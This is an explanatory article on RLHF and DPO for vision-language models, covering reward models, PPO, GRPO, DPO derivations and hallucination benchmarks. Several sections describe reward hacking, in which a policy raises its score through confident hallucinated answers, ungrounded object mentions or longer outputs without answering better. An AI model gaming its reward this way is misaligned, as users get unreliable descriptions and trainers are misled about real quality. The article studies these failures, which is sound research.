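# Instability, reward hacking and reward-model cost in RLHF for vision-language models

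## How a vision-language model is trained against a learned reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model towards the answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the VLM so that its answers score higher.

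RLHF was already widely used for text-only language models before it was applied to VLMs. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied it to images in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* and released the model LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first successful attempt of its kind. Critics of the method have three complaints, each about a particular part of the procedure: training is unstable, the VLM can raise its score without answering any better, and the extra networks cost too much.

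### From image to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and inside the network each token is a vector (a list of numbers). An image has to arrive in the same form. A vision encoder, a network already trained on pictures, cuts the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A projector then converts those vectors to the length that the language model expects. For LLaVA, the open model on which much of this research builds, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix as the projector:

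$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the vision encoder, $Z_v$ the patch vectors, $W$ the trainable matrix and $H_v$ the resulting visual tokens. The language model takes the visual tokens and the text tokens as one sequence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that an image in LLaVA has 576 patches, and so 576 visual tokens.

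Newer models shorten the sequence by merging neighbouring patches. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages over blocks of that grid to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 by 2 block into one token with a small two-layer network, and the number of tokens varies with the image's resolution (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same patch, merge and project design, in which $N_p$ patches merged in blocks of side $s$ give $N_p/s^2$ visual tokens.

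The rest of the network cannot recover any detail lost at this step. The same is true of the reward model, which is normally a VLM itself. Sun and colleagues trained two VLMs with a reward model that had a higher image resolution and a larger language model than the smaller of the two.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model under training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given an image $I$ and a prompt $x$, the policy produces a response $y$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

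$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the length of the response. Supervised fine-tuning raises this probability for a set of example answers. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 examples and computed the loss on the answer tokens only, so that the model learned to produce answers and not questions. They trained the projector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then the projector and the language model together, and kept the vision encoder frozen throughout.

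This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples, including their mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images, and Sun and colleagues point out that some of the text does not match its image. The loss also does not compare possible answers with each other. A model trained on it can learn the style of a good description and still hallucinate, meaning that it makes statements the image does not support.

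### Fitting the reward model

Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same image and prompt and a label for the better one. Sun and colleagues sampled responses from their fine-tuned model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 such labels. The researchers instructed workers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements, and to consider helpfulness only when the two tied.

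The preference labels in RLHF sometimes come from a model rather than from people. For *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a safety dataset with about 93,000 training pairs and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, do most of the labelling. They showed it each pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time, and kept the label only when it chose the same response both times.

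The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned VLM with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Sun and colleagues compute that number from the vector at the final token. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, average the vectors over all tokens instead and train only the language model and the new scoring layer.

Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns a difference in scores into a probability that one response beats the other:

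$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The preferred response is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

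If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A one-point lead for the preferred response gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, while a one-point lead for the other response gives a loss of 1.31. Only score differences matter, so adding five points to every answer about a given picture would not change the loss. The image is an input to $r_\phi$, but the loss falls whenever the preferred response scores higher, regardless of which feature of the input produced that order.

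### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The last stage needs images and prompts but no example answers. The policy writes its own, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\left[\, r_\phi(I,x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of images and prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, a response that has become twenty times likelier than it was under the reference model loses about 0.3 points of reward.

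This KL penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), a study of text-only models, calls the penalty crucial because optimising the reward model's score without it makes the text less coherent.

PPO has to turn one score for a whole response into an adjustment for every token. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) gives the usual description for VLMs, in which the state $s_t$ consists of the image, the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The KL deduction is applied at every token, while the reward model's score is added only at the last one.

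To judge a token in the middle, PPO uses another network, the critic $V$, which predicts from $s_t$ how much reward is still to come. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better things went than the critic predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the KL deduction, $\delta_t$ is the critic's error over a single token, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. Zhang and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, which reduces the formula to the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction.

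The policy should now make tokens with a positive advantage likelier and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but without lurching. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit each update by maximising

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

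The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ means an average over the tokens in the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $\rho_t$ is the factor by which a token's probability has changed since then. The clip function limits that factor to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10, the objective stops growing once that probability rises to 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 when it is negative. The limit is one-sided because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. When an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the unclipped term is smaller, so the full correction still applies. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged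 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. Clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the current batch, whereas the penalty compares it with the reference model, which stays put for the whole run. A long series of small, properly clipped updates can still carry the policy a long way. (The formula that Zang and colleagues print has the reference model in the denominator of $\rho_t$, which is not how Schulman and colleagues define it.)

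One training step then runs as follows.

1. The policy writes a response to each image and prompt in a batch, and the software stores the probability of every token. These stored numbers serve as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so no extra network is necessary for it.
2. The reward model takes the image, the prompt and the finished response, and returns one score.
3. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens, which fixes the KL deduction.
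4. The critic predicts the reward still to come at each token, and the algorithm works out the advantages.
5. The algorithm updates the policy with the clipped objective, and updates the critic to shrink the squared gap between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The reward model and the reference model do not change.

All four networks usually start from the same fine-tuned VLM. The policy starts as that model, the reference model is a copy, and the reward model is a copy with a scoring layer. Sun et al., Zang et al. and Zhang et al. all start the critic from the reward model. This shared origin can weaken the reward model. In early experiments, Sun et al. found that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's responses, which they traced to the poor match between image and text in the fine-tuned model it was copied from.

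### Doing without the critic

Researchers have been keener to remove the critic than any other part. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a text-only mathematics model, gives two reasons: the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token when only the last token receives a score.

Critic-free algorithms get their expectation from other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, samples $k$ responses and compares each one with the average of the rest:

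$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response after the KL deduction. The algorithm treats the whole response as a single action and makes no attempt to value partial responses. Because the other samples are independent of this one, subtracting their average leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, compares each response with the average of the full group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

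$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response and $G$ the number of responses in the group. In the basic version every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and it subtracts the KL term from the objective directly instead of from the reward.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one question about a photograph, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Ignoring the KL term, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.3.

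| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Both algorithms make the last answer likelier and the other three less likely, even though all four rewards were positive. But only the RLOO advantages depend on the scale of the rewards. If the scores had been 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10, the RLOO advantages would have been a tenth as large, and the GRPO advantages would not have changed. If the reward model gives slightly different scores to a group of nearly identical answers, that group can therefore change the policy as much under GRPO as a group with real differences in quality.

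The saving requires more sampling, since a comparison needs several responses to each prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Neither algorithm removes the reward model. The scores in the GRPO formula can come from any source, and *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model.

### Reward hacking and the three complaints

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. Sun and colleagues show a photograph of a riderless parked motorcycle with a question about the rider's gender. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and their fine-tuned version answered that it was a man. Suppose a reward model has learned to give high scores to confident, specific answers and fails to detect that the seat is empty. It would score "A young woman in a red jacket" above "nobody is riding it". PPO would make such answers more frequent, and the reward would rise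 while the descriptions got worse. The KL penalty would slow this down, but it would not change which answer scores higher.

Reward hacking is a standing objection to RLHF. The policy may exploit weaknesses in a misspecified reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe for a text-only model, runs its learned-reward stage last so that the policy spends less time training on a reward it could exploit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of hacking that affects models that take images but is absent from text-only training. A reward bonus for citing visual evidence encourages the policy to mention objects it has not grounded in the picture.

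Researchers often mention instability only in passing, as a reason for choosing another method. In *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present SIMA, in which a VLM ranks its own answers and then trains on the resulting pairs. In their review of earlier work, they write that LLaVA-RLHF's method, "involving rewards, policy, and value, is complex and often unstable". They instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and describe it as simpler and more stable. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same contrast in their survey, where they call reinforcement learning sensitive to reward design and to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses by hand.

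Critics mean different things by "unstable". Ahmadian and colleagues mean that PPO takes specialist skill to tune, and they keep the reward model while discarding most of PPO. According to the statistical review, instability is especially likely when the reward model is imperfect, a problem that a better optimiser would not solve. The word can also refer to anything from a noisy reward curve to training collapse, in which outputs degenerate or performance falls sharply and does not recover. Wang and colleagues do not specify which meaning they intend.

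The objection to the resources this training requires is mostly about the number of models. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO may need to hold four models in memory at once and train two of them. *Relax* (2026), a paper on software for reinforcement learning with text, images and other media, attributes significant memory and computation overhead to the reward model and critic together. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the work of generating and scoring new responses throughout training, and the time needed to collect preference data and fit a reward model before reinforcement learning can begin.

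## The case for training without a reward model

RLHF uses the preference pairs only to fit the reward model, and the rest of training depends on that model's scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy can learn directly from the pairs, with a loss very similar to the one that trains a reward model. Their method, DPO, needs no critic and no new responses during training, and they found that it worked with almost no tuning.

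### From the KL-penalised objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises, with any reward function $r$ in place of the reward model. For one image $I$ and one prompt $x$, dividing that objective by $-\beta$ gives a quantity that the policy $\pi$ should minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(I,x,y) \right]$$

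Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The product is the reference model's probability for each response, scaled up when the reward is high. These products do not add up to 1, so the next step divides them by their sum, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(I,x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

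The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(I,x)$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

This formula is of little direct use, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can also give the reward in terms of the best policy:

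$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same image and prompt. Both have the same $Z$, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

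Suppose a reference model has only two answers to the question about the parked motorcycle: "a woman", with probability 0.6, and "nobody is riding it", with probability 0.4. The rewards are 0 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The scaling factors are 1 and 7.39, $Z$ is 3.56, and the best policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83. Working back from these probabilities, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −0.127 for the first answer and 0.073 for the second. These values differ by 0.2, as the rewards do, although neither equals its original reward.

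DPO removes the separate reward network. The policy still has an implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which DPO fits to the preference pairs just as RLHF fits a reward model. DPO also keeps the reference model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of that model. PPO measures the KL penalty on responses the policy has just generated, whereas DPO computes its ratios only for the two responses in each pair.

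Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update for each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It moves towards 1 if the implicit rewards rank the rejected response higher, and towards 0 as the policy learns the pair. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues left this weight out, the language model could degenerate.

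The derivation assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Under these conditions, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that for any reward function, exactly one reward written as a ratio of two policies implies the same preferences and the same best policy. The derivation also assumes that $\pi$ can take any shape and that the preferences are fully known. In practice, the policy is a network of fixed size, and the dataset covers a few thousand pairs of responses out of an enormous number of possible pairs.

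The algebra also suggests a reason for PPO's instability. Leaving out the $\beta \log Z$ term does not change which policy is best, but it can make the updates very noisy. A critic can estimate the term, but critics are hard to train. DPO needs no estimate because the term cancels. This is a good reason to expect smoother training, but it does not show what the policy will learn from the preference pairs. DPO did as well as PPO or better in the original experiments, which used text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

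### Correcting the hallucinated words

For images, advocates of DPO also argue that labels comparing whole descriptions give too little detail about errors. *RLHF-V*, by Yu, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of two long descriptions of a clock tower. One gives the time as 11:50 and the other as 11:20, but the clock shows 15:26. Each description also has its own strengths and mistakes elsewhere. An annotator who can only choose between the two cannot record that both times are wrong, and the label used to train the policy does not identify which words decided the choice.

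The researchers instead had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments. The original response becomes the rejected one and the corrected version the preferred one. Because the two texts match everywhere else, differences in style or length cannot easily explain the label. The researchers collected 1,400 such samples, using responses from the VLM Muffin. The average response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions 20% and numbers 17%.

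Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally, so a short correction has little influence on the total. Dense DPO, the variant that Yu, Yao and colleagues introduced, uses a weighted average instead:

$$\log \pi(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u} \log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i\in y_c} \log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

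Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is the extra weight on corrected tokens, set to 5. In a response of 64 tokens with 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens get 6% of the weight under an equal average and 25% under this one. Dividing by $N$ stops longer responses from scoring higher because of their length. The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

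The paper's headline 34.8% fall in hallucination is a relative reduction in hallucinated objects on MHumanEval, a set of 146 questions and description tasks for which human annotators marked the errors.

| Model | Responses with a hallucinated object | Responses with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Muffin, fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
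| RLHF-V with dense DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7% | 72.6% |

More than half of RLHF-V's responses still contained some hallucination. Preference training also accounts for only part of the improvement, since supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with short human-written answers, alone produced half of the overall fall in hallucination. The fine-tuning did not reduce hallucinated objects, however, so the headline figure does seem to come from the corrections. The evidence for the dense loss is thin, because two percentage points on 146 samples is about three responses.

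LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained with PPO and 10,000 labelled pairs, did worse on both measures. But the two systems have different vision encoders, language models and training data, so the comparison cannot show that DPO is better than PPO. In a more informative experiment, Yu, Yao and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 of the hallucination rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrected samples reduced hallucination as much as roughly ten times as many rankings. This is good evidence that corrections are an effective form of label, whichever algorithm uses them.

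### Preference pairs from models

Human corrections are expensive, and later projects had models produce the preference pairs. In SIMA, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues built on LLaVA-1.5, the VLM answers each prompt twice. It generates the first answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and the second by random sampling. It then chooses the better answer, following instructions to check objects, relationships and attributes. On 500 pairs, its choices matched the researchers' 89.8% of the time, compared with 78.2% without those three criteria and 95.6% for GPT-4V.

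The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.8% to 40.9% after the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs from 17,000 prompts. SIMA needs no outside judge, but it depends on reference answers from LLaVA's instruction data, which it includes in the judging prompt. Much of the judging is therefore a comparison of one text with another. The reference answers contain mistakes, and a mistake can decide which response wins.

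Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, do without reference answers and break the judging into small questions.

1. The policy writes several responses to the same image and prompt, with only the random seed changed, so that they share a style.
2. A language model splits each response into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
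3. An open VLM answers every question. A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes".
4. The response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt and filter them so that preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same average length.

People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs produced by splitting the task, but with only 66.7% when the same VLM gave each response a single overall score. With LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter VLM, as judge, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing hallucinations fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with labels for the image. The judge does not have to be stronger than the policy. When OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter VLM, judged its own responses, its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

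DPO avoids fitting a reward model and running it during training, but a person or model still has to judge the responses to produce preference pairs. In RLAIF-V, collecting these pairs for the smaller model took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, while DPO training took 6. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* reports another 1.2 hours of data collection and half an hour of training for the claim splitter, a small language model.

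### Why fixed pairs go stale

A preference pair is most useful when it contains a mistake that the policy would make. As training proceeds, the policy becomes less likely to produce the rejected responses in its dataset, and the weight on those pairs shrinks. Meanwhile it may start to make other mistakes that appear in no pair. PPO does not have this problem, at least not in the same form, because it scores responses that the current policy has just written. (Its reward model can go stale instead.)

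The mismatch can exist from the first step if the pairs come from a different model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the careful human corrections from RLHF-V, and it still hallucinated in 28.5% of its descriptions. When they used the same prompts but had LLaVA-1.5 write the responses and LLaVA-NeXT judge them, the rate was 10.1%. They attribute the difference, in the supplement, to the fact that none of the responses in the released RLHF-V dataset came from this version of LLaVA. Muffin and the original LLaVA wrote about two thirds of them, and both models' hallucination scores correlate negatively with those of LLaVA-1.5 across question types.

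Iterative DPO deals with this by collecting new preference pairs in each round. The current policy generates responses, the judge labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. RLAIF-V used four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The gains can run out quickly. For the 13-billion-parameter version of SIMA, the first round helped most, the second helped less, and average performance levelled off in the third.

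Running DPO in repeated rounds removes part of its original appeal, because the policy has to generate new responses each round and a judge has to score them. It is still simpler than PPO because generation, judging and training happen in sequence, there is no critic, and researchers can inspect or filter the pairs before using them.

### Whether DPO learns from the image

Fresh preference pairs do not guarantee that the policy learns from the image. The policy can lower the DPO loss by using any feature that distinguishes the two responses, just as a reward model can lower its own loss, and differences in wording alone may be enough.

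In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much DPO relies on the images in its preference data. They trained one copy of Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, and another on the same pairs with the images removed. They evaluated both copies on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6. Bunny scored 2.11 before training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. The copy trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

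So the images in the preference data contributed little to what Bunny learned from ordinary DPO. DPO also showed no clear improvement when the researchers increased the number of preference pairs. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, DPO with images slightly lowered the MMHal-Bench score, from 2.19 to 2.14, and raised the hallucination rate from 57% to 65%.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. The first keeps the question and the response fixed and changes the image:

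$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I_l,x)}\right)$$

Here $I_w$ is the original image and $I_l$ is a damaged version made by a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The wording is the same on both sides, so the model can reduce this loss only by using the image. Cropping worked better than substituting an unrelated picture, which is too easy to tell apart from the original.

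The derivation of DPO does not justify this term, because two different images have different values of $Z$ and the $\beta \log Z$ terms no longer cancel. mDPO omits them anyway, so the term has to be justified by experiment.

The second addition by Wang, Zhou and colleagues is an anchor term, $-\log \sigma(\hat r_w)$, which grows as the preferred response becomes less likely relative to the reference model. Without it, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls faster.

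| Training of Bunny | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | Hallucination rate, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term contributes more than the anchor, and the two work best together. The biggest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17. This would be expected if the policy had started to rely on the image instead of the question's premise. Part of the fall in hallucination occurs because the model mentions less. On AMBER, another hallucination test, Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4% of the labelled objects under mDPO, down from 74.1% under DPO.

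The no-image test was limited to one small model and one short benchmark. Yu, Yao and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on that benchmark because its notes on each image are incomplete. The test also did not cover pairs with better controls on wording. In RLAIF-V, where both responses come from the same model, replacing the preferred ones with human-written corrections raised the hallucination rate from 10.1% to 25.7%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the change introduced superficial patterns that the policy could learn instead of accuracy. DPO is therefore best suited to pairs whose wording reveals as little as possible about which response is preferred.

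### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Training without a reward model may not prevent reward hacking. The original DPO paper left this question open after noting a slight decline in performance late in training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) investigated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using text-only models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

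Researchers trained models of different sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss they tried seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the policy can move from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its share of wins rose and then fell, as earlier research had found with explicit reward models. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO.

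This fits the definition of reward hacking if the implicit reward counts as the training reward. The policy gets better at separating preferred from rejected responses while its summaries get worse. Length is one feature it can exploit, and weaker models relied on it more, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

The cause seems to be different from the one in RLHF, where a reward model can give a high score to a strange response that the policy has just written. In DPO, the problem arises because new responses are never scored and the loss doesn't directly limit the probability of responses outside the dataset. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, the first two of which are equally likely under the reference model. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. A policy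 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same DPO loss as one with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which nearly always gives the response that nobody judged.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a toy problem with a single preference pair. Both responses in the pair became less likely, while probability moved to sequences absent from the training data. A full KL penalty would register this change because it is measured on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO's ratios cover only the responses in the dataset.

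In the summarisation runs, however, quality improved as the probability of preferred responses began to fall, and declined only when the probability had fallen further. This complicates the argument for mDPO's anchor, which is meant to correct any fall below the reference model's probability. The anchor did help Bunny, but mostly in combination with the image term.

In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to summary quality, so a developer who watches only these numbers could train well past the best point. Detecting the decline requires an outside judgement of new responses, which adds to the judging that DPO still requires. These experiments involved no images, so they don't show how early the decline begins in a VLM.

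### Recent use

DPO has nonetheless become a standard tool for VLMs. In a September 2025 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama 3 among the models fine-tuned with it, and report that Meta used a hybrid of DPO and reinforcement learning for Llama 4. They consider DPO well suited to large-scale preference tuning but think reinforcement learning is better for complex or custom goals, because a preference pair records only that one response is better than another.

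Much of the newer work in the survey changes the preference pairs or how they are weighted. One project employed 58 annotators and experts for two months to rank responses, and adjusted the strength of the reward signal during training. Another applied a mixed preference loss to VLMs with up to 76 billion parameters and had the models rank the responses themselves. A third used iterative DPO for visual reasoning and a language model to filter out incorrect answers.

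## The case for keeping the reward model and improving it

Once trained, a reward model can score anything the policy writes, so it can supply the judgements of new responses that DPO lacks. It can also score responses to tasks with no single correct answer, such as describing a photograph. Supporters of RLHF therefore treat a weak reward model as a reason to build a better one. Zang and colleagues argue that researchers working with images settled for variants of DPO because they had no good reward models.

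This argument depends on the assumption that a better reward model leads to a better policy. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of that assumption.

### LLaVA-RLHF and its longer answers

Sun and colleagues fitted their reward model to 10,000 human comparisons, and in early runs it sometimes missed hallucinations. They also noticed that models trained with RLHF tended to write longer answers. Readers and automatic graders may like longer answers, but each extra sentence about an image may mention something that isn't there.

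Even the finished model, LLaVA-RLHF, has this habit. When asked where one photo was taken, the supervised model replied in one sentence that it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF wrote three sentences and named George Bush Intercontinental, although the reference answer gives only the city, based on a welcome sign. Sun and colleagues present the longer reply as more helpful.

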